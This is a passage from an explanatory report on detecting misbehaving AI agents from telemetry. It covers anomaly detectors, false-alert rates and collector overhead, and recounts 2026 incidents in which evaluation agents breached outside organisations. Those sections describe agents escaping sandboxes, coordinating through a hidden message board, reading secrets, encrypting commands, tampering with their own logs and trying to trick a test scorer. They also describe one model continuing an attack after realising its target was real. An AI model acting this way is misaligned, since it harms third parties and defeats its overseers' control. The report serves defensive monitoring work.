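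Suppose Example Co has recorded 500 connections from the invoice agent and has sorted their destinations into 20 categories. One category contains the three services the job needs, another software-update servers, and a third any unfamiliar internet address.

| Destination | Count | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three usual services | 490 | 491/520 | 0.06 |
| Software-update servers | 10 | 11/520 | 3.86 |
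| Unfamiliar internet address | 0 | 1/520 | 6.25 |

In run B, the connection to 203.0.113.50 would score 6.25 and stand out. But a high score only means that an event is rare. If Example Co's mail provider moved to an address that the company had not yet listed, the first harmless email to that address would also score 6.25.

The highest possible score also depends on how many connections have been recorded. After only ten, an unfamiliar address would score 3.40, because its probability would be 1/30 rather than 1/520. An alert threshold of 5 would flag run B after 500 connections but not after ten.

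A baseline is more informative if it covers one agent doing one task. If the invoice agent also prepared an annual report, a combined baseline would make the two jobs harder to tell apart. But a separate baseline for the report would take decades to become useful, because that job runs only once a year.

Some failures produce no unusual events for a detector to score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies a detector that compares each step with a reference from successful runs, and notes that an omission barely changes the structure of a run. If the invoice agent left out one charge, it would still call the same tools, start the same program and contact the same addresses.

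### A model that reads the trace

A language model can assess whether the records of a run fit the task, as AgentSight's second model does. This method needs no history of earlier runs, but the model can make errors that are hard to predict and, as with AgentSight, may read text that an attacker planted.

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters to label OpenTelemetry traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. The training set had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the set concerned attacks. After training, the model correctly answered 74% of 70 security questions, up from 43%.

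The detector did much worse on 30 traces, half of them harmless. It labelled ten of the 15 harmless traces malicious, which gives the reported false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. Of the 15 malicious traces, it labelled nine malicious and six suspicious. If a company treated both labels as alerts, the detector would flag every trace and be of no use.

One of the false alarms was a workflow that queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed it, as the invoice agent does every morning. The model classified it as data theft. Del Rosario then rewrote the prompt to explain that most business workflows are harmless and included this kind of workflow as an example, but the results did not change.

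Del Rosario concludes that better prompts cannot correct a bias from training. One alternative prompt and 30 traces are too little evidence for such a general claim, but they show that this detector isn't ready for use without human review. The paper calls the 30 traces real in one place and synthetic in another, so its results may not hold for a working system.

Larger models without special training also have trouble. *Structural Baselines Matter* cites a study of agent runs that falsely appeared to succeed. The study tested five models as judges with five kinds of prompt, and no combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

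### TraceAegis

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis, which combines a baseline with a language model. It uses only the tool calls that an MCP gateway records, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts. They tested it on agents including one that reads a patient's symptoms, uses a tool to find which clinic departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each.

1. TraceAegis takes the tool calls from normal runs and arranges the tools into levels according to the order in which the agent calls them. All the department checklists are on one level, because the agent can fetch them in any order.
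2. It splits each run into short units. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model turns similar units into a rule, for example that knee or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics.
4. For a new run, TraceAegis checks whether each unit has appeared before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions of its rule hold.

If a tampered tool sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, the order of tool calls would be familiar, but the symptom wouldn't match the rule. A detector that checked only the order of calls would miss the mismatch.

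Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they collected 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. The tool calls were real, but the researchers wrote the requests and created the anomalies.

With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 score of 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score. The levels contributed most to the improvement. Without them, the score for the clinic agent fell to 0.756 because the model mixed several departments into one rule.

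Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences of calls, and half contained familiar sequences with the wrong content. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis detected all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences but 130 of the 150 with familiar ones. For the clinic agent, it did slightly better on familiar sequences, detecting 148 of those 150 runs and 141 of the 150 with unfamiliar sequences.

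The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking its results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disturbances. The researchers don't report how many harmless runs it flagged at the company, so it's hard to judge from this result how well it would work there in daily use.

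### How much the content of tool calls matters

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) examined what information a detector needs. The main test used RAS-Eval, a public set of agent sessions on 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. It included 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's input, its output, or both. The detectors judged each session only after it had ended, so they could support an investigation but couldn't block an attack.

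Some detectors received only metadata (the tool's name, the length of its reply and a number computed from its arguments). Others received content, in the form of a numerical summary of the meaning of the arguments and replies. With the same type of neural network, AUROC was 0.64 for metadata and 0.917 for content. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 with content, catching 93% of the attacked sessions and flagging 7% of the harmless ones.

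A company that keeps Claude Code's default settings has records much like Zavrak's metadata, because they leave out the text of arguments and results.

The comparison exaggerates how much content matters in general, because the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed the text passing through the tools rather than the choice of tools. Run B changes which programs run, and kernel records would show that without any conversation text.

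Small changes to the content were still hard to detect. In one test, a neural network caught only 37% of the 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed only a tool's input. A wrong bank account number on an invoice would be such a change. Detection was also weaker on ATBench, a second public set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, where the best AUROC was 0.784.

Zavrak also found that the way researchers divide their data can make a detector look much better than it is. If they split sessions at random between training and testing, the same task can appear in both sets. Each task tends to use its own tools, so the detector can learn to recognise tasks that were often attacked rather than the attacks. For one neural network using metadata, AUROC was 0.898 with a random split and 0.640 when the test contained only new tasks. With content, AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

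Splitting by task doesn't remove every shortcut. All the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style.

### Detecting faults in working agents

Pathak and colleagues looked for failures rather than attacks. They recorded OpenTelemetry traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, each made up of several agents. They ran 525 different prompts through the first and 112 through the second, and varied the model and the instructions. The stock-market data contained 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces. The paper gives the total as 4,275, but these counts add up to 4,725.

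One detector, SVDD, learned only from normal runs, which is a practical advantage because a company will have many more normal runs than failed ones. SVDD classified 96% of the stock-market runs and 90% of the research-writing runs correctly. XGBoost, which also learned from labelled failures, reached 98% and 95%.

These results are partly circular. The researchers' script labelled a run anomalous if it repeated a tool, and the features that most influenced the detectors included the number of tools and steps. The detectors could therefore do well by learning the labelling rule. The runs they missed tended to be short and to take a wrong path without repeating anything.

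Pathak and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Zavrak, and Del Rosario all used records of tool calls and model calls, not kernel events. Only Del Rosario trained on model-generated traces. The others used traces of real agent runs, but mostly on tasks that researchers had written. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform on kernel records from a company's ordinary work.

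### The base-rate problem

Even a detector that does well in a study can produce mostly false alerts in practice, because bad runs are usually much rarer there.

Suppose a large company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and one of them is bad. Its detector catches 98% of bad runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it will raise:

- 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 correct alerts
- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alerts

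Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.98 / (0.98 + 99.99), or just under 1%. A reviewer would have to check about 100 harmless runs for each bad one.

Catching every bad run would barely raise the detector's precision, which would still be about 1%. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one in every 10,000 harmless runs.

The detectors in the recent studies fall far short of that. The last column of the table applies each detector's false-positive rate to the company's 10,000 daily runs. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pathak and colleagues state this rate, but it can be calculated from the other figures they report.

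| Detector and test | Bad runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent | 96% | 3% | About 330 |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | 93% | 7% | About 700 |
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | About 710 |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD, stock market | 96% | 3% | About 330 |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD, research writing | 98% | 24% | About 2,400 |
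| Del Rosario, "malicious" label only | 60% | 67% | About 6,700 |

The rows are not a ranking, because each test used different data and a different definition of a bad run. Some tests were also small. The 24% comes from 49 harmless runs and the 67% from 15.

The stock-market and research-writing results show that accuracy is a poor measure of false alerts. SVDD classified about 90% of the research-writing runs correctly but flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. Nearly two-thirds of the test runs were anomalous, so mistakes on harmless runs had a limited effect on accuracy.

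### Ways to reduce false alerts

A company can make detection easier by giving each agent a narrow purpose. The clinic and purchasing agents followed fairly fixed workflows, which probably helped TraceAegis, and the invoice agent's work is narrower still. The invoice agent also runs only once a day, so a detector that flagged 1% of its harmless runs would give Example Co three or four false alerts a year. Most alerts would still be false, but someone would have time to check each one properly.

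Combining signals can help at any scale. Suppose the company with 10,000 daily runs has one detector for unusual programs and another for unusual network addresses. Each catches 98% of bad runs and flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and the company raises an alert only when both flag a run, it will catch 96% of bad runs and have about one false alert a day. Precision rises from 1% to about 49%.

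In practice, the two detectors' mistakes will often have a common cause. For example, a new version of `make-pdf` might start a helper program and contact its developer's server for updates, which would set off both detectors. Requiring both to agree also misses attacks that only one can detect, such as a theft that uses only familiar programs.

Knowing the task helps a detector judge actions that are rare but expected, and harmful actions that look routine. If the invoice agent reads a year of charges, a detector with access to the day's assignment can check whether someone asked for an annual report. To catch a wrong bank account number, Example Co could compare the number in the `write_pdf` call with the one in its own accounts. This simple check would be more reliable than a rarity score, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

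### Keeping the baseline up to date

An agent's usual behaviour changes over time, which engineers call drift. If every run starts getting unusual scores on the same day, the cause is more likely to be a new model, instruction or tool than an attack.

Forrest and colleagues handled changes to `sendmail` by rerunning their standard set of messages on each version of the operating system and each configuration they tested, which gave them a separate baseline for each. Example Co could likewise save the inputs from several dozen past mornings and rerun them in a test environment whenever it changed the agent's model, instructions or tools. It would then have a new baseline before the changed agent did any real work.

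Test runs are unlikely to cover all normal behaviour. Hofmeyr and colleagues also collected normal behaviour from computers in everyday use, and they doubt that anyone can collect every normal variation. Live data contains more of this variation, but it may also contain an attack, which the detector would then learn to treat as normal.

When the baseline consists of exact sequences, one bad run is enough to corrupt it. If run B entered the baseline for `make-pdf`, the three sequences containing `fork` would match from then on. TraceAegis has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues designed it so that new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove learned ones. To undo a mistake, a company would have to rebuild the baseline without the bad run.

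Rarity scores change more gradually. Suppose nobody acts on the first alert, and the theft in run B happens on 50 mornings while the baseline updates daily. The baseline would gain 150 ordinary connections and 50 to the attacker's address. The score for an unfamiliar address would fall from 6.25 to 2.65, below that of the harmless software updates. Because the category covers every unfamiliar address, the attacker could then switch to a new address without raising the score.

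Example Co can reduce this risk by waiting a few weeks before adding new runs to the baseline, and by leaving out any run with an unexplained alert. It should also keep a list of the runs in each baseline, so it can build a clean one if it discovers an attack later.

Saved inputs need checking too. If they included the 40 rows from run B, they would also include the customer's note, and the rerun could repeat the attack and record it as normal.

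No update schedule helps if the agent has behaved badly from the start. If `make-pdf` had copied every invoice to an outside server since its first day, the connection would have a low rarity score, and only a fixed rule or a person who knew the job would flag it.

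## What did the records show in the agent incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of at least five other organisations. Both developers kept detailed records of these runs, but the earliest breach, in April, went unnoticed until late July. Of the five organisations, only Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is known to have noticed the activity without being told.

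### Messages in a package store

The longest record comes from OpenAI. Its agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate each run from the internet and from other runs. The company ran an internal package store, a server that held copies of software packages for the agents to install. Many agents used the same credential to access it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store on 12 May asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

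An access log for the store would show permitted requests from an authorised identity. As with `billing-jobs` at Example Co, that identity alone would not show which agent wrote a note.

The log could still have revealed the message board. In a later version, which agents set up on 8 July, each message was the name of a folder. OpenAI's timeline gives the first message's time, request method and success code, which are standard fields in a web server's access log. If the log also kept the path of each request, it contained the messages themselves. A reviewer who read the folder names would have seen agents asking one another for help, though a search for refused requests would have found nothing. The entries differed from those of a normal run, but someone had to read them or write a rule to flag them.

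In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

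The alert had worked, and the responders had found its source. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but the activity may have seemed acceptable because a port sweep is less surprising from an agent in a hacking test than from one that prepares invoices.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the next alert on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the package store unavailable late the previous day. Responders examined the store and found an unauthorised user account, unfamiliar repositories, add-on scripts and changed settings, which together showed that someone had gained administrator access.

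OpenAI responded more strongly this time. It took the store offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It then removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. But it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within two days agents had internet access and a new message board.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident an operational security failure rather than a result about AI capability. He blames the design of the sandbox, in which supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access. The first two alerts support his view that ordinary security practice failed. But the agents' ability to find new vulnerabilities also mattered, because they found another route after OpenAI had closed the ones it knew about.

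### The alert of 19 July

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls. The calls were associated with the package store's roles, which are sets of permissions that a program can take on. OpenAI doesn't say where the tool's data came from, but cloud providers normally record such calls in their access logs.

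This alert started the response that uncovered the whole incident. It came from an identity signal, which is closer to an access log than to execution telemetry. But it concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's infrastructure that day, eight days after the first access to Hugging Face's systems.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also stresses identity. It notes that the agents relied heavily on exposed service credentials once they could run code, and recommends monitoring how machine identities behave.

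OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained root access to one of OpenAI's machines. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the sensors.

The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and contacted the company so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised when it received this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident. In its own investigation, Hugging Face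 had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security telemetry. The company found the intrusion because several signals fitted together, though no single alert was decisive.

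Hugging Face doesn't list those signals, so its account doesn't show whether access logs or execution telemetry contributed more. The company published its disclosure five days after the first access, so detection was possible within days. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests people had been slow to see some of the alerts.

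Hugging Face needed more than its own logs to find out what the agents had done. The agents had worked from a sandbox hosted by another company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face's technical timeline is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

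Investigators used those logs to identify the shell commands the agents had run, then matched the commands with Hugging Face's records from its API and the machines that process datasets. The resulting sequence covered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. An execution record supplied most of the sequence, and Hugging Face's records helped confirm what had happened on its side.

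This was partly luck. A company under attack usually can't expect to recover the attacker's logs, and the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face used language models to help decipher most of those commands.

Hugging Face also used models to analyse the combined log, which it says took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

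The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It also quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that every destructive request the agent made to a cloud API included a setting that only simulates the action. A log that recorded each operation's name but not its parameters could have made these simulations look like real destructive attempts.

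A third party, a security vendor, also had some records. Its sponsored article in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*, describes two public repositories where the agents had stored their working files. Through its monitoring, the vendor catalogued 544 objects uploaded over about eight and a half hours and recovered 510 of them. It could reconstruct the operation command by command, but only for a small portion of a campaign that lasted more than four days.

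Elastic later matched the stages of the intrusion to its security products' detection rules, many of which watch for suspicious behaviour on a host. Such rules might have raised an alert earlier, but Elastic sells these products, and matching rules to a published account of an attack is easier than detecting the attack among a company's ordinary activity.

### What the agents' reasoning added

Two outside groups examined the incident from OpenAI's side: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do.

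Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents can be hard to count from a victim's logs because many may work through the same outside machine and the same stolen credentials.

The second change concerned the motive. From the commands and its own logs, Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. In the transcripts, the agents' main reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Either aim could have led to many of the same commands, but the reasoning in the transcripts helped to tell the two aims apart.

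The transcripts were imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues had so much text to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. Wijk and colleagues confirm that agents tried to tamper with logs of their own runs, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the investigators saw no successful edits to the source transcripts.

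### Anthropic's three evaluation breaches

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

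The models had been taking part in hacking exercises against fictional companies. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environments.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, so the evidence had been available for at least 12 weeks before anyone looked for it.

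The transcripts also showed what the models believed about their targets. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was probably real and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A log at the target would have shown when the requests ended, but not why the model stopped sending them.

A much simpler record, a log of network connections, could have exposed the problem earlier. The environments were supposed to have no internet connection, so any connection to an outside address broke a fixed rule and could be detected without a baseline or the model's reasoning. In one incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

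The same rule would have been less effective in OpenAI's sandboxes. Agents there reached the internet through the package store, so a connection record from the sandbox could have shown only a permitted internal destination. OpenAI would have needed records of the store's outgoing connections to see where the traffic went next.

Anthropic notified all three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the access. In another incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its transcripts.

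### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked another of its agents to research medical spending, and the agent gained access to a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (1 December 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had also created a small test file on the server, but said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

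OpenAI found the case while reviewing old runs for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not intend. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, almost eight weeks after the access. According to Information Age, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

The news took about another month to reach Australia. OpenAI sent an email on 10 September to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident several days later.

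Services Australia had not itself detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government investigation would examine why. One difficulty is that the agent used the portal's public interface without an account or password, so an access log would have had no user identity to compare with a baseline. Unusual requests or a new file on the server might still have stood out.

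In its statement, as reported by Cyprus Mail, OpenAI also mentioned activity involving several other Australian government websites and services. Information Age describes a failed attempt to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare shortly before the portal was accessed. Such an attempt might appear in the institute's access log as a series of refused requests.

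### Which records led to each discovery

| Discovery | Time from access to discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Within five days | Several security signals that a model connected |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | Nine days | An alert about identity-related API calls, then matching credentials |
| OpenAI finds the Medicare access | Almost eight weeks | A review of old agent runs |
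| Anthropic finds its three incidents | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | A review of evaluation transcripts |

The two quickest discoveries came from automatic monitoring that was already running. People found the other cases in the agents' own records, but only after deciding to search them. The difference in speed reflects when people used the records more than which kind is better. Once Anthropic started looking, it found its incidents in a day.

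The evidence for execution telemetry is therefore mixed. Records of agents' actions were essential for reconstructing what happened and finding old cases. But OpenAI's decisive alert came from an identity-related signal. The evaluation continued after the port-sweep alert, which concerned what programs were doing on the network, and better telemetry would not have corrected the decision to continue.

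These are also only the incidents that somebody found, so they can't show how many others each kind of record would miss. None of the companies has published a test comparing its different kinds of records.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic's plans are fairly general. It intends to expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, improve its investigation tools and check its outside partners more rigorously.

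OpenAI says it is introducing a common monitoring baseline, a minimum set of records that all its research systems must produce. These records cover identity and access, network activity, and changes to the cloud services that control other systems. OpenAI is also installing more sensors on individual machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges, and placing tripwires, which are decoys that should raise an alert if an agent touches them.

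The largest change is that OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought of its most advanced models during training and evaluation runs. Previously, it mainly monitored agents that its staff used for coding. It aims to extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools. The monitors are other models, which check an agent's reasoning and actions together for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

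OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alerts the system raises, and developers can more easily design a monitor to catch an incident when they already know how it unfolded. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned remedies.

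The port-sweep alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the breach, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The company has therefore also changed its rules for responding to alerts. The most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

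The port sweep was real, so a similar rule for that alert would have required a pause on 27 June. OpenAI is also writing criteria for when staff must escalate a case, and these will include unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such criteria, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it.

A company that buys an agent may not be able to monitor the agent's reasoning this way, because some harnesses, including Claude Code, don't export the model's extended thinking.

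## What does collection cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed records of the runs they later investigated. Keeping such records takes processor time, storage, and people to read and protect them.

### Processor time in agent tests

Two research groups timed Claude Code with and without a kernel collector. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three programming tasks, running each task three times with the collector and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later tested AgentSight alongside their own AgentLoupe, with five runs. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with a collector running.

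| Task | AgentSight, first test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues describe their overhead as less than 3%. It averaged 2.9%, but exceeded 3% on two of the three tasks.

With so few runs, chance could explain much of these differences. In the first test, the 4.9% slowdown for writing code was a delay of 1.1 seconds, which a slightly longer reply from the model could have caused. The task that AgentSight slows most also differs between the two tests, and neither paper reports how much individual runs varied. When Bao and colleagues turned off AgentLoupe's label passing, compiling took 22.97 seconds, compared with 23.00 seconds with no collector. A collector can't make a compiler faster, so this difference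 must be noise.

AgentLoupe's 7.7% overhead for compiling is harder to dismiss, because this task involves little waiting for the model. Turning on label passing added 1.8 seconds. Bao and colleagues write that compiling minimises the overhead of label passing, but their figures show the largest percentage increase for that task.

Cui and colleagues report that Agent-Warden, which tracks files without reading prompts, made their test workloads take 0.2% to 3.5% longer. They also found that the system used 0.6% to 3.7% more processor time.

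### Why a busy server may differ

An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, and a kernel collector does little work during that wait. If local work takes a share *s* of a task's time, and the collector slows that work by a fraction *c*, the whole task takes longer by a fraction *s* × *c*.

If an agent spends 90 seconds of a 100-second task waiting for the model, a collector that slows the remaining 10 seconds of local work by 30% adds three seconds, so the measured overhead is only 3%. On a server that runs local work continuously, the same collector would have an overhead of 30%.

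Spare processor cores can also hide the extra work of collection. The collector can process its records on one core while the agent uses another, so the task still finishes on time. If other agents are already using every core, the collector has to compete with them for processor time.

Monitoring slightly slows even the programs that nobody wants to monitor. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) measured this delay on a laptop. Its eBPF program took 61 nanoseconds to recognise that a process was not a target and stop, which was 4.6% of the time the call took. This is negligible for the invoice agent, but on a server that makes a million such calls a second, it would use about 6% of one core.

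### Overhead and lost events under heavy load

Tests of general-purpose collectors better show what happens on a busy machine. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) compared their own collector with five others. They set the collectors to record the system calls needed to trace how data moves between programs and files, including every read and write. One test imitated a mail server, which creates and deletes many small files. The other ran a shell script that repeatedly started a tiny program.

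The table shows the processor time each collector used, as a percentage of the time used by the program under test.

| Collector | Mail-server test | Shell-script test |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| CamFlow | 50% | 39% |
| Sysdig's open-source tool | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| Linux audit system | 900% | 118% |

In the mail-server test, Sysdig's tool also dropped about 60% of events, and Tracee and Tetragon dropped about 90%. Dropping events reduces a collector's workload, so the table understates the overhead of complete collection. The Linux audit system lost no events in an earlier test on a smaller machine, but it slowed the mail-server program by a factor of about eight.

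These results show the risk of turning on all logging. They don't apply to Tetragon's default settings, which record only process starts and exits, and Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that its developers may never have intended it for continuous logging of system calls. Losses also depend on the workload. Sysdig's tool lost almost nothing while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, because a compiler spends most of its time calculating and makes relatively few system calls. Compiling is closer to a coding agent's work than running a mail server is, and Tracee and Tetragon still lost a significant share of events in that test.

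Sekar and colleagues also explain that collectors fall behind because passing them each record takes too long. On their 12-core machine, putting one record in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the collector to read it took another 2.9. At 3.7 microseconds a call, a collector can handle a few hundred thousand calls a second, while a busy machine can make millions.

eAudit avoids most of this cost by working in batches. It gathers 100 records in a separate buffer for each core before moving them to the shared one, and it wakes the collector once every eight batches. The cost per call becomes 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds. In the tests, eAudit lost no events even at about 17 million calls a second.

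*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested eAudit independently of its designers, Sekar and colleagues, and also found that it lost no events. eAudit added 5.9% to processor time in a network test and 12% in a file test. Four other research systems, which turn events into provenance graphs, lost at least 90% of events in most tests.

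One of those four, SPADE, gets its records from the Linux audit system and lost 91% to 99% of them. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the audit system loses nothing. The settings may explain the difference, because Houssel and colleagues kept each system's defaults while Sekar and colleagues tuned theirs.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues report how many kernel events their collectors lost during the overhead measurements. A company that tests a collector should therefore run a program that makes a known number of system calls, then count how many the collector recorded.

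### The volume of harness records

The volume of telemetry depends on three numbers:

bytes per day = sessions per day × events per session × bytes per event

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) gives realistic figures for the number of records the harness produces. It analyses all 45 sessions of the Copilot coding agent on one Intel engineer's workstation between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 102,233 records, including 20,577 tool executions. That is about 2,270 records and 457 tool executions per session.

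If a company had 10,000 such sessions a day and each record took up 1 kB, the harness records would come to:

10,000 × 2,270 × 1 kB = 22.7 million kB, or about 23 GB a day

The records in the study were a little smaller, at about 0.7 kB each, which would give about 17 GB a day.

These sessions averaged 52 prompts, and 42% lasted more than a day. The engineer started about one every four days, so producing 10,000 a day would take roughly 37,000 such engineers. A company with many short runs would do better to measure its own sessions than to use this average.

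Transcript sizes also varied widely around the average. Six of the 45 transcripts were larger than 2 MiB, and those six held at least 48% of the data. A company that kept only the beginning of each session would save a lot of storage but lose much of the evidence from its longest sessions.

### How kernel events multiply the volume

One tool call can lead to many kernel events. Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, claims that about seven processes appear at the kernel level for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from early use of Sysdig's own product, and the article doesn't explain how Sysdig measured it.

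If the figure held for the Copilot sessions, 457 tool executions would start about 3,200 processes per session. The collector would record more process starts than the harness's 2,270 records, and it would also record files and connections.

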